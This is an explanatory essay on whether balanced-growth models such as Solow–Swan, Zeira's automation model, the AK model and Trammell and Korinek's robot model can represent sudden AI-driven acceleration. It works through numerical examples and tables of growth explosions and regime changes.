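# Can balanced-growth models represent sudden acceleration in AI capabilities?

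## What is a balanced-growth model, and what would count as a discontinuity?

A balanced-growth model is a set of equations for an economy in which output, capital and technology all settle into growth at constant rates. The standard case is the Solow–Swan model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published independently in 1956. In it, an economy saves a fixed share of what it produces, turns the savings into machines and buildings, and uses technology that improves at a rate set outside the model. The economy ends up growing by the same percentage every year, wherever it starts.

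Economists have since extended the model in many directions, and some now use it to study how artificial intelligence would affect growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the newest form of an automation that has been under way for at least 200 years. Another view, which they trace to I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, is that an AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass human thought. A model built around constant growth seems poorly suited to studying such an event, but how poorly depends on the model's mechanics and on what people mean by "sudden", which has at least five meanings in this debate.

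### How the Solow–Swan model works

The model starts from a production function, a rule that gives total output Y from the inputs:

Y = K^a (AL)^(1−a)

Here K is capital (buildings and equipment), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. Because A multiplies L, doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. Economists call the product AL effective labour, and technology that enters in this way labour-augmenting. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

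If a = 1/3, doubling both capital and effective labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent. Raising it another 26 percent takes twice as much new capital as the first increase did. These diminishing returns to capital are why the model converges to balanced growth.

Three more assumptions complete the model. The economy invests a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, so capital changes by sY − δK. The workforce grows at rate n. Technology grows at a constant rate g. As *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) explains, exogenous growth models like this one assume this rate without modeling its causes.

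The useful variable is capital per unit of effective labour, k = K/(AL). It rises when investment outruns the wear on capital and the growth of effective labour together:

dk/dt = s k^a − (n + g + δ) k

In a numerical example, the workforce grows at 1 percent a year, technology improves at 2 percent and capital depreciates at 5 percent. *Transitional dynamics. Barro-style growth regressions* (Groth 2014) lists these values as standard. To keep k constant, the economy must invest the equivalent of 8 percent of its capital stock each year: 5 points replace worn-out capital, 1 point equips new workers and 2 points keep pace with technology. With a saving rate of 24 percent, investment exceeds this 8 percent when k is low, because each unit of capital yields a lot of output, and k rises. When k is high, investment falls short and k falls. In the steady state, investment equals the required amount,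 the capital stock is worth s/(n + g + δ) = 0.24/0.08 = 3 years of output, and k is about 5.2.

Once there, the economy is on its balanced growth path, where capital and output grow at 3 percent a year and output per worker grows at 2 percent. The 2 percent is g, which was an input to the model. Saving, depreciation and population growth affect the level of the path, but not how fast output per worker grows along it.

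The model also describes how the economy returns to its balanced-growth path after a disturbance. In *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, McQuinn and Whelan (2006) express this return in terms of the capital-output ratio, which closes its gap to the steady state at the rate (1 − a)(n + g + δ). In the example, that rate is 2/3 × 8 percent, so about 5.3 percent of the gap closes each year, and half of it closes in about 13 years.

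Suppose a war destroys 65 percent of the capital stock. The capital-output ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and output per worker drops 29 percent below its old path. Output per worker then grows at 4.7 percent a year at first, at 2.9 percent after 13 years and at 2.4 percent after 26. So the model can produce fast growth, even for decades, but this growth slows from the start.

A policy that raises saving has a similar effect. If the saving rate rises from 24 to 30 percent, growth in output per worker rises to about 2.7 percent and then gradually returns to 2 percent, leaving output per worker about 12 percent above its previous path. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which would permanently change the growth rate.

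Real economies may not converge at 5.3 percent a year. Groth gives 2 to 9 percent as a reasonable empirical range, which implies a half-life of 7.6 to 34.7 years. The low end comes from older cross-country regressions, and to fit it the model needs a capital share of about 0.75, which is defensible only if "capital" includes education and skills. McQuinn and Whelan used data on 96 countries and found about 7 percent. They attribute the lower estimates partly to the common assumption that technology grows at the same rate everywhere, when productivity growth plainly differs between countries. The convergence rate affects how quickly capital would catch up with a burst of new technology, but not how quickly technology itself could advance, because the modeller chooses technology's growth rate, g.

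### Why economists wanted constant growth

The preference for steady growth came from data, or at least from impressions of it. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor listed several "stylized facts" that he thought any theory of growth should start from. In the modern version of his list, output per worker and capital per worker grow at rates that have no trend, and the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income going to capital and labour have no trend either. All of these facts hold on the balanced growth path of the Solow–Swan model. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) reports that economists still treat consistency with Kaldor's list as the minimum requirement for a credible growth model.

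They also point out that Kaldor's article only summarised patterns that others had documented, and that those patterns came from before 1950. So they checked his list against postwar data up to 2017. For the United States, their trend lines are at a capital-output ratio of 2.89, a gross return on capital of 11.1 percent and a labour share of 68 percent. The worked example gives 3, 11.1 percent and 67 percent, with a saving rate of 24 percent chosen to produce those values.

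The Kaldor facts fit the American and British data reasonably well, but not exactly. Output per worker has grown more slowly in both countries since the 1970s. The American labour share has fallen since 1990, and the British capital-output ratio has risen, mainly because of higher house prices. Herrendorf and colleagues also deliberately left out France, Germany, Italy and Japan, where postwar growth was largely a long recovery towards the balanced-growth path. The Kaldor facts therefore describe a stable period in a few rich economies.

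Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call constant exponential growth "a recent historical anomaly", because world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. Economists kept the models that generate steady growth and dropped many that did not, so a surviving model's prediction of steady growth is rather weak evidence that future growth will be steady.

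Requiring balanced growth also restricts the kind of technology a model can contain. If output per worker grows at a constant rate forever, and capital and labour keep constant, nonzero shares of income, then technology must act as if it were multiplying the number of workers. This result goes back to Hirofumi Uzawa in 1961, but Jones and Scrimgeour (2004) could not find a clear statement and proof of it, so they supplied one in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*.

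Balanced growth requires labour-augmenting technology because output can be invested to create more capital but not more workers. On a balanced path, capital grows as fast as output, so capital per worker keeps rising. With diminishing returns, the return on capital would fall unless labour-augmenting technology increased the effective number of workers as fast as capital grew. Under any other kind of technological change, the return on capital would change over time.

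The production function in the worked example, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, allows gains in capital's efficiency to be treated as gains in labour's. If technology made capital 4 percent more efficient each year, the equation could be rewritten, with a = 1/3, as though workers were becoming 2 percent more efficient. This works only if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is exactly one. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as putting the elasticity between capital and labour today at one or lower.

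Uzawa's theorem implies that a technology will push the economy off the balanced path if its effect is not equivalent to multiplying the number of workers. Aghion and colleagues find that automation is usually such a technology. In their model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automating a task concentrates labour on the remaining tasks and spreads capital more thinly over more tasks. Balanced growth is possible only in special cases. Otherwise the capital share or the growth rate tends to rise, and sometimes both do.

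### Three quantities that could jump

People who argue about sudden AI progress often mean different quantities. Some mean A, the technology term in the model, and others mean gross domestic product (GDP), the real-world counterpart of Y. Still others mean AI capability as researchers measure it, for instance by test scores or by the length of the tasks a system can complete.

Economists cannot observe A directly, so they infer it from output, capital and labour. If A doubles, the economy produces as much as it would have with twice the workers and the same capital. An AI system could improve enormously without changing A if firms did not use it or it were good at things that matter little for output.

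Computing capabilities can improve rapidly without economic growth speeding up. Aghion and colleagues find that calculation speed rose by a factor of about 10^11 between Colossus, the British wartime machine of 1943, and the fastest supercomputer of 2016, doubling roughly every two years. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period and may have slowed.

A growth rate also depends on how the variable is measured. Models of AI research track the level of AI technology rather than its effect on GDP, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this level "has no natural units". Squaring such an index doubles its growth rate, though nothing in the world has changed. The Solow–Swan A avoids this problem because its unit is the worker. Test scores are worse, because a score capped at 100 percent has to flatten even if the underlying ability keeps rising.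 Herrendorf and colleagues show that even measured GDP growth can slow gradually in an economy with several sectors solely because of the standard way of chaining prices.

### Five things called discontinuous

The simplest case is a jump in level, where a quantity rises suddenly and then grows at its old rate. AI capability could jump when a developer releases a system far ahead of its predecessors, and A could jump if many firms adopted such a system at once. Capital cannot jump upward in this model because the economy has to save for it, so after a jump in A, GDP would make part of its eventual gain immediately and the rest over years. The term "level effect" can mislead here, because the rise in saving described above has a level effect but causes no jump in output at any date.

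A jump in the growth rate puts a kink in the path of the variable, usually technology (A) or GDP, but the level itself doesn't jump. If the growth rate of technology, g, rose from 2 to 4 percent a year tomorrow, the level of technology would look ordinary that day and would take about 35 years to reach twice that of the old path. Trammell and Korinek give the Industrial Revolution as the historical example, with world growth rising from near zero to over 2 percent a year. That change took generations, so it looks like a jump on a chart covering ten thousand years but not on one covering a hundred.

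In a smooth acceleration, the growth rate rises but no single date marks a break, so it is not strictly a discontinuity, however dramatic it may feel. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes such a path for AI capability, driven by "generation time", the time it takes for one round of AI helping to build better AI. Growth is exponential while humans do the research. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and each round gets shorter, becomes exponential again at a much higher rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off. Someone who saw only the middle of that curve might well report a break in the trend or predict that capability will become infinite.

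Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion, which are accelerations that never stop. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. They suggest that Vinge had Type II in mind, while Ray Kurzweil's singularity of about 2045 looks more like the start of Type I.

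Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 2 percent a year. The first keeps growing at that rate. The second follows a Type I path, where the growth rate itself grows by 2 percent a year. The third follows a Type II path, where the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the quantity's current level, so each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before.

| Year | Constant growth: level | Type I: growth rate | Type I: level | Type II: growth rate | Type II: level |
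|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.4% | 5.6 | 4% | 4 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 9.9% | 52 | 10% | 25 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 12.1% | 156 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 7.2 | 14.5% | 514 | 200% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 14.8% | 595 | infinite | infinite |

For most of the century, the quantity heading for infinity is the smaller of the two explosive ones. An observer in year 50 who tried to identify it by picking the one growing faster would be wrong. The definitions depend on where a path ends up, and no finite run of data can settle that without a theory of what drives the path.

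The infinite output in the last row is physically impossible, as Trammell and Korinek note, and so is exponential growth that lasts forever. They treat both explosion types as benchmarks that an economy might resemble for a while, until land, energy or something else limits its growth.

The Type II definition refers to output, but much of the AI literature applies the idea to technology. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines a "software intelligence explosion" using the percentage rise in the growth rate of AI technology when its level rises by 1 percent and outside inputs stay fixed. That figure must stay above zero, without shrinking towards it, however high the level goes. On the Type II path in the table it is always 0.5. On the Type I path it starts at 1, falls to about 0.14 by year 100, and keeps shrinking towards zero, so that path fails the test. Any path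 that passes reaches infinity in finite time, which is a stronger condition than "self-sustaining acceleration" suggests. The condition applies only to technology, and output may not follow the same path. Aghion and colleagues work through a case in which machine intelligence becomes infinite but output does not, because production also needs physical tasks that the intelligence cannot speed up enough.

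A regime change is a change in the equations or their parameters, whereas the other four senses concern a quantity's path over time. It need not cause a jump in any quantity. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which firms could build robots from the start but find it unprofitable while wages are low. As capital accumulates, wages rise until robots become profitable. Capital can then substitute for labour, and the economy follows a different growth law, but GDP does not jump at the threshold. A jump can also occur without a regime change. If technology doubled overnight in the Solow–Swan model, the equations would stay the same and the economy would head back to 2 percent growth on a higher path.

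## Can a sudden acceleration be put into the model from outside?

Yes, and this is easy because the economist chooses the level of technology, its growth rate and capital's share of income, and can change any of them on a chosen date and calculate what follows. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, points out that exogenous technological progress may speed up or slow down from time to time, but the model cannot explain why.

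The examples below start from the same economy as before, with a capital share of 1/3, a saving rate of 24 percent and capital worth three years of output. Output per worker grows at 2 percent a year and total output at 3 percent.

### Technology doubles overnight

Suppose A doubles overnight. The economy then has the equivalent of twice as many workers but the same machines. Because output depends on (AL)^(2/3), it rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Wages rise by the same factor, since workers still receive two thirds of output.

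The rest of the gain comes from investment. If output was 1 and capital was 3 before the shock, output is now 1.59 and the economy invests 24 percent of it, or 0.38. Depreciation takes 0.15, so capital grows by 0.23 in the first year, or 7.7 percent, compared with 3 percent before. Growth in output per worker is one third of the growth in capital per worker plus two thirds of the growth in technology:

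1/3 × 6.7% + 2/3 × 2% = 3.6%

As capital accumulates, its growth slows. The economy returns to its steady state once capital, like the other input, is twice what it would have been. Output is then also twice its old path. Output makes about half of the climb from 1.59 to 2 times its old path in 12 years, and growth falls back towards 2 percent throughout the climb.

This is a common student exercise. *Change in productivity*, a university problem on the Solow–Swan model, comes with an application that lets students choose starting and final parameters and see the path between them.

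The overnight jump happens only if existing machines and workers can use the new technology at once. Solow's Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), describes an alternative he had modelled by 1958, in which much new technology reaches production only through new equipment. Output would then rise as firms installed that equipment, without the initial jump to 1.59. The evidence he reported was mixed. Edward Denison, who studied the sources of American growth, concluded that the idea had no explanatory value. Edward Wolff compared seven rich countries between 1880 and 1979 and found that those that invested fastest also had the fastest technical progress, but Solow noted that fast progress could equally have made investment more attractive.

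### Technology growth jumps from 2 to 10 percent

Now suppose the level of technology stays where it is, but from tomorrow it improves by 10 percent a year. Output does not jump. Capital per worker is still growing at 2 percent, because the economy has the same output to invest as it had yesterday. Growth in output per worker therefore becomes

1/3 × 2% + 2/3 × 10% = 7.3%

Higher output then leads to more investment, capital grows faster, and growth in output per worker rises towards 10 percent. The table below compares the two shocks. "Output" is output per worker relative to its path without the shock.

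| Years after the shock | Technology doubles: output | Technology doubles: growth | Faster technology growth: output | Faster technology growth: growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 3.6% | 1.00 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 3.4% | 1.06 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 3.3% | 1.12 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 3.2% | 1.18 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 1.69 | 3.1% | 1.33 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1.77 | 2.7% | 1.82 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4% | 3.70 | 9.4% |
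| 30 | 1.92 | 2.2% | 7.95 | 9.8% |
| 50 | 1.97 | 2.1% | 38.7 | 10.0% |

The economy with the one-off doubling is richer for the first nine years, but after 50 years the other economy is almost 20 times as rich.

Capital never fully catches up with the faster technology. To keep capital per unit of effective labour constant, annual investment now has to equal 16 percent of the capital stock instead of 8 percent. With an unchanged saving rate, the capital-output ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the gross return on capital doubles from 11 to 22 percent. Output per worker ends up about 29 percent lower than if capital had kept pace.

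The economist assumes the long-run growth rate of 10 percent. The model derives the initial rate of 7.3 percent, the slow rise after it and the higher return on capital, none of which is obvious from that assumption.

### Automation raises capital's share

In both examples, AI makes workers more productive. It could also take over their tasks, which changes a different number in the model. Joseph Zeira proposed a model of this in 1998, and Aghion and colleagues give a simple version. Output comes from a list of tasks, each with a weight, and the weights add up to one. People perform a task until someone automates it, after which one unit of capital can replace one unit of labour. The production function becomes

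Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

This looks like the earlier production function, but a is now the combined weight of the automated tasks, so automation raises it. Technology, A, now multiplies the whole expression, so it raises the productivity of both capital and labour.

If A grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g plus a times the growth of capital per worker. On a balanced growth path, capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker. Calling that common rate x gives x = g + ax, and so

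x = g/(1 − a)

Dividing by 1 − a acts as a multiplier because better technology raises output, the economy invests part of the extra output in capital, and the new capital raises output again. The larger capital's share, the more each round of extra output adds to the next.

With a capital share of 1/3, this kind of technology has to improve by 1.33 percent a year to match the base economy's 2 percent growth. The table below holds that rate fixed and raises capital's share overnight. It leaves out any immediate jump in output, whose size would depend on how much better capital is than labour at the newly automated tasks.

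| Capital's share | Multiplier | Growth per worker at once | After 50 years | In the long run | Time to close half the gap in the capital-output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 13 years |
| 2/3 | 3 | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 21 years |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 36 years |

The long-run column shows Zeira's result, a dramatic increase in growth. But the economy approaches these higher growth rates slowly, and the larger capital's share is, the slower the approach. With a share of 0.9, growth is still below 5 percent after 20 years. The formula alone therefore describes an economy several generations away.

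The result also depends on how technology enters the equation. If technology had stayed purely labour-augmenting and kept improving at 2 percent, long-run growth would be 2 percent at every capital share below one. Automation raises long-run growth in Zeira's model because technology keeps improving capital too, at an assumed rate that doesn't fall as people do fewer of the tasks. The model also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, so the tasks people still perform do not become a bottleneck.

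In this version of the model, two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share. Aghion and colleagues note that this conflicts with the Kaldor facts. One possible explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks for workers as fast as they automate old ones, which would keep the value of *a* constant. The third shock therefore requires automation to proceed faster than the creation of new tasks, which it did not clearly do in the past.

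### When capital can do everything

Zeira's formula breaks down when capital's share reaches one, because it then divides by zero. At that point labour drops out of the production function, and output is proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Economists call this the AK model. Trammell and Korinek give A a simple meaning in this setting, as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. The economy invests sY, which equals sAK, and loses δK to depreciation. Capital therefore grows at the rate sA − δ. Output is A times K, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

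growth of output = g + sA − δ

In the base economy, annual output is 1/3 of the capital stock. Suppose machines alone can at first produce as much as machines and workers did together, so that A starts at 1/3 and output does not jump. Growth in total output then rises immediately from 3 percent to 1.33 + 24 × 1/3 − 5 = 4.3 percent. If a machine could instead build its own equivalent in a year, so that A started at 1, growth would immediately rise to about 20 percent.

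If A starts at 1/3 and improves by 1.33 percent a year, the growth rate rises to 7.5 percent after 25 years, 12 percent after 50 and 55 percent after 150. Like A, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion. A Type II explosion would need stronger feedback, for instance from output to the pace of technological progress. In this model, technology improves by 1.33 percent a year however rich the economy becomes.

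Without any improvement in A, the AK economy would grow at a constant 3 percent. Raising the saving rate from 24 to 30 percent would permanently increase growth to 5 percent, whereas in the Solow–Swan economy it only raised the level of output.

These calculations keep the saving rate fixed, but people might save less as they got richer. Trammell and Korinek find that this would stop the acceleration only if people's willingness to postpone consumption in return for interest fell quickly enough as their consumption rose. If that willingness stays above some minimum, the rising return on capital keeps consumption accelerating.

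Economists had reasons to distrust the AK model long before anyone applied it to AI. A graduate textbook chapter, *The Solow model*, finds it empirically implausible because labour receives about two thirds of the income from production. Solow objected that the model requires exactly constant returns to capital. If returns diminish even slightly, accumulating capital cannot sustain growth by itself, and if they increase slightly, output becomes infinite in finite time. In his example of increasing returns, 20 percent more capital yields a little more than 21 percent more output, a difference that might be too small to detect in data. With 10 percent of output invested and capital worth one year of output, output would become infinite in about 200 years.

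Full automation weakens both objections. Labour's present share of income is weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do all the work. And if machines are the only input, there is reason to expect constant returns, since twice as many machines can run twice as many copies of the same factories.

But the second reply fails if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where land receives 5 percent of income and automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent. Zeira's formula then applies again, with a multiplier of 20. At the 1.33 percent used above, long-run growth would be constant at about 27 percent a year, more than 13 times the original rate. Even a small share for land therefore turns the Type I explosion back into balanced growth. Trammell and Korinek call this a technicality when land's share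 is small, and it would surely be one to people living through such rapid growth.

### What the economist has to supply

These examples include a jump in the level of output, a jump in its growth rate and an acceleration without limit. A model designed around steady growth can therefore represent a discontinuity, but only if the economist supplies its date, size and cause from outside the model. The equations would be the same if technology had doubled because of cheap fusion power instead of AI. When Aghion and colleagues derive the Type I explosion, they assume that all tasks are automated "as of some date".

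They are equally open about this in another simulation, where automation switches on and off every 30 years. The result looks somewhat like recent American history, with a high capital share and slow growth. But they chose the timing, and they say other parameter values would produce a wide range of outcomes. Different values can even change whether capital's share is later above or below its level at the date they highlight.

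Newer models of AI also contain assumptions of this kind. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives its AI productivity shock a persistence of 0.85, so 85 percent of the shock is left after one period and about 4 percent after twenty. This is reasonable for studying a temporary disturbance, but it rules out a permanent acceleration by assumption.

Whether a shock raises or lowers growth can also depend on the rest of the model. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an unexpected shock makes more entry-level tasks automatable. Output jumps, as it did when technology doubled in the base economy, but then grows more slowly forever. So even in a model, an early jump in output is poor evidence of faster growth later. The paper limits the size of the shock because a larger one would make long-run growth collapse.

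Solow complained that growth theorists insert a favourable assumption, pull out "the very plum they have inserted" and tend to think they have proved something. His example was the effect of an innovation on A. If each innovation raises A by a fixed percentage, spending more on research permanently raises the growth rate, but if each adds a fixed amount, more spending produces only a one-time jump in productivity. Solow did not know which assumption was better, and choosing the first amounts to assuming that research can permanently raise growth. For the same reason, the second shock above is no evidence that AI could make the economy grow by 10 percent a year.

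But an economist can defend leaving out the cause. Solow accepted that the economy affects technological progress, since firms plainly spend money on research in the hope of profit. But he doubted that anyone could say something useful about the process in a form that fits into a model of the whole economy. Fields of research open and close unpredictably, and projects often find something nobody was looking for. Aghion and colleagues give a similar reason for treating automation as exogenous. They could model the research that leads to automation, but the results would depend on detailed assumptions that nobody yet knows how to make.

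Separating causes from consequences also lets people who disagree about AI work on the same problem. Someone who expects full automation in ten years and someone who expects it in two hundred can agree on what it would do to wages, the return on capital and growth. Trammell and Korinek begin by treating AI that can drive growth without labour as an advance from outside the model, and they give no probabilities for their scenarios. I. J. Good's self-improving machine and a long series of ordinary inventions could lead to the same AK economy, and an economist can study its growth rate without deciding which would produce it.

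This defence works only if the cause of the acceleration doesn't change the model's other parameters. The example above doubled technology while holding the saving rate, depreciation and population growth constant. If the technology that doubled A also made existing equipment obsolete, depreciation would rise and the economy would be poorer than the table suggests. The model would include that effect only if an economist anticipated it and added it.

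It also works better for the long run than for the years just after the shock. In his Nobel lecture, Solow said that economists had invented growth theory to compare equilibrium paths, and that it dealt poorly with departures from them. The calculations above assume that everyone who wants a job has one and that all saving becomes investment, even just after technology doubles. Solow doubted that economists had, or could have, a really good theory of how markets value assets in turbulent conditions, and those valuations influence how much firms invest. If an economy leaves its equilibrium path, he argued, it will not return to the old one, because it will have accumulated a different amount of capital. In a 2001 addendum, he noted that cheap computing lets economists calculate a model's whole path instead of relying on its steady state. That makes the early years easier to calculate, but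 the results still depend on the assumptions about how firms and households behave during the upheaval.

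## Can the model change regime by itself?

A model can change regime by itself if it includes a production method that firms know about but do not yet find worth using. The economist specifies both methods at the start, and wages and prices determine when firms switch. The switch changes the simpler equation that describes how the economy grows, but not the parameters of the full model. Trammell and Korinek's robot model, mentioned in section one as a regime change without a jump, needs only one more parameter than the models above.

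### When robots become worth building

In this model, firms can use capital in two ways. As equipment, it helps workers produce, just as in the Solow–Swan model. As a robot, one unit of it does the work of θ workers, so it takes 1/θ units to replace one worker. If z is the share of capital that firms use as equipment, output is

Y = A (zK)^a (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−a)

While firms build no robots, z equals 1 and this is the ordinary production function. One more unit of equipment then adds aY/K to output. The same unit built as a robot adds θ times the wage, or θ(1 − a)Y/L. Robots pay only if the second amount is larger, which means that

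K/L > (1/θ) × a/(1 − a)

Suppose a is 1/3 and θ is 0.05, so that replacing a worker takes 20 units of capital. The threshold is then 20 × 1/2 = 10 units of capital per worker. Suppose also that the economy has 5 units per worker and is on the balanced growth path of the earlier examples, where capital is worth three years of output. Each worker then produces 1.67 units a year and earns 1.11. A robot using 20 units of capital to save that wage would return 5.6 percent a year, while equipment returns 11.1 percent, so nobody builds robots.

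But capital per worker and wages both grow at 2 percent a year, so after 35 years both have doubled. The robot still costs 20 but now saves 2.22 a year, or 11.1 percent of its price, so firms start to build robots without needing a breakthrough that year.

During those 35 years, output per worker grows at 2 percent, capital's share stays at one third and the return on capital doesn't change. These figures would be the same in an economy where robots were impossible.

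Better robots would make the crossing happen sooner. If θ also rose by 5 percent a year, it would come after about 10 years instead of 35. Trammell and Korinek note that people who expect full automation soon mostly base that expectation on this kind of improvement. In their model, the switch would still happen without it, but later.

### Growth after the crossing

Past the threshold, firms divide their capital so that equipment and robots earn the same return. In the example, a third of each additional unit goes into equipment and two thirds into robots. The production function then simplifies to a straight line:

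before: Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

after: Y = 1.44 A (L + 0.05 K)

At 10 units of capital per worker, both equations give an output per worker of 2.15 A, so output doesn't jump. In both, one more unit of capital per worker adds 0.072 A, so the growth rate doesn't jump either. Only the curvature changes. Each additional unit of capital per worker adds less output than the one before until the crossing, and a constant amount after it.

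The table shows the economy over the century after the crossing, with saving, depreciation, population growth and technology as before. "Output" is output per worker relative to what it would have been if robots had never become available.

| Years after the crossing | Capital per worker | Growth of output per worker | Capital's share | Gross return on capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
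| −35 | 5 | 2.0% | 33% | 11.1% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.0% | 33% | 11.1% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 2.1% | 38% | 12.7% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 2.2% | 43% | 14.5% | 1.02 |
| 30 | 18.7 | 2.4% | 48% | 16.6% | 1.06 |
| 50 | 30.3 | 2.9% | 60% | 21.6% | 1.20 |
| 100 | 187 | 6.0% | 90% | 42.2% | 3.5 |

The growth rate eventually rises without limit, so this is the start of a Type I explosion. But after twenty years, growth is only 0.2 percentage points higher than before, a difference people would easily attribute to a good decade.

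It starts slowly because robots that are worth building can still be too expensive to multiply by themselves. At the crossing, an additional unit of capital produces 11.1 percent of its own value each year. If the economy invests 24 percent of that output, it replaces 2.7 percent of the unit each year, but 5 percent wears out. Capital could not maintain itself without human workers until technology had improved for about 47 more years. Trammell and Korinek say that rapid growth follows full substitution unless people save very little or capital replicates slowly, and with these numbers the second exception applies for about half a century.

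Wage growth does change abruptly, from 2 percent a year before the crossing to 1.33 percent after it. Before the crossing, wages rise partly because technology improves and partly because each worker has more equipment. Afterwards, more capital means more robots competing for the same work, so only technology raises wages. After 50 years, output per worker is 20 percent higher than it would have been without robots, and the wage is 28 percent lower. If robots kept improving by more than 4 percent a year relative to their cost, wages would fall.

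### Why output does not jump

Firms switch to robots when capital earns the same return in robots as in conventional equipment, so the first robot adds as much to output as the equipment it displaces. The gain comes later, as the economy accumulates capital that would have added less to output under the old method. This holds for any technology that gradually becomes profitable.

It doesn't hold if the economy jumps past the threshold. Suppose the economy had 5 units of capital per worker and robots suddenly became ten times as productive. The threshold would fall to 1, far below the economy's current level. If firms could convert their equipment into robots at once, output would jump by 36 percent and growth in output per worker would rise to 4.8 percent. But the tenfold improvement would be another shock from outside the model, like those in the last section.

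A gradual crossing can still cause a jump in the growth rate if capital adjusts fast enough. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes an economy where computers at first only complement workers. Their price halves every two years, and eventually it becomes profitable to build machines that do people's jobs. With parameters he calls conservative, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year before that point and by 45 percent a year after it, doubling every 18 months. The paper helped inspire Trammell and Korinek's robot model, and in both, the switch happens because of a price comparison.

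The results differ so much because Hanson assumes that the economy can produce any amount of capital instantly and that investors always require the same return. Saving therefore never limits how many machines get built, whereas in the example above the economy has to save for its robots out of 24 percent of output. Hanson's other important assumption is that the price of computers keeps falling by about 30 percent a year. Once machines can replace workers, that price decline applies to more than a quarter of the inputs to production, up from 2 percent.

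Neither assumption about saving seems right for a real transition. A gross return of 42 percent would surely attract more investment than the fixed saving rate allows, but factories and chips take time to build. The 45 percent is therefore better read as a growth rate the economy might approach than as a forecast for the first year. Hanson also concedes that in his simplest model computers stay in a small part of the economy until they can suddenly take any job, whereas automation seems to happen more gradually. He reports that his results hold when machines take over one type of job after another.

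### Does the switch have to happen?

Trammell and Korinek argue that if someone can build machines that do all human work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make the machines profitable. They conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share will likely come at some point, whether or not economic data suggest it is close.

Whether the model can change regime by itself depends on whether technological progress makes robots more productive as well as workers. In the model, A multiplies the whole production function, so a robot that can replace one worker today can still replace one worker in 35 years, when workers are twice as productive. That is plausible if progress consists of better tools and methods, because robots can use those too. If it consists of people becoming more skilled, a robot of fixed quality replaces an ever smaller fraction of a worker. The threshold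 then applies to capital per unit of effective labour, which is constant on a balanced growth path, so the economy never crosses it.

Another of Trammell and Korinek's examples has this property. Robots produce goods in a separate sector, and progress raises only the productivity of workers in the ordinary sector. Wages rise forever, but robots become profitable only if robots themselves improve. With a Cobb–Douglas production function, the two kinds of progress produce identical data while there are no robots. So an economy heading for a regime change can look the same as one that will never have one, because they differ in an assumption about machines that don't exist yet.

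Robots do improve in practice, so the economy is rather unlikely to stay in the old regime permanently. But the claim that wages alone will cause the change of regime is weaker than it first appears.

### Automation on a timetable

The robot model treats all work as a single task. The simulations by Aghion and colleagues use their task model from section one, in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other. These simulations take the pace of automation as given.

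In the first simulation, automation is the only technological progress, and each year it takes over a constant fraction of the tasks people still do. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces long-run growth of 2 percent. Half of all tasks are automated after 69 years and 90 percent after 230. Almost all tasks are eventually automated, yet growth is steady and labour still receives about two thirds of income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend only a third of their income on them, while the few remaining human tasks are essential and stay expensive.

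So transforming nearly every job in the economy can produce the same steady growth as transforming none, but only within limits. Aghion and colleagues add in a footnote, crediting Pascual Restrepo, that if automation is too fast relative to investment, capital's share goes to one and the economy turns into the AK model. Machines rather than people are then the scarce input. In their formula for capital's long-run share, this happens when the investment rate no longer exceeds growth plus depreciation. With a saving rate of 24 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the limit is growth of 19 percent a year, which corresponds to automating about 9.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

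Trammell and Korinek describe a related switch, which they credit to Korinek and Suh. If there are ten machines per worker and a machine can do an automated task as well as a person, firms have enough machines to do all the automated tasks until about 91 percent of tasks are automatable. If automation goes further before the economy has built more machines, people and machines work on the same tasks and become perfect substitutes at the margin. This economy would change regime because it had too little capital for the tasks machines could do, whereas the robot economy did so because it had accumulated so much.

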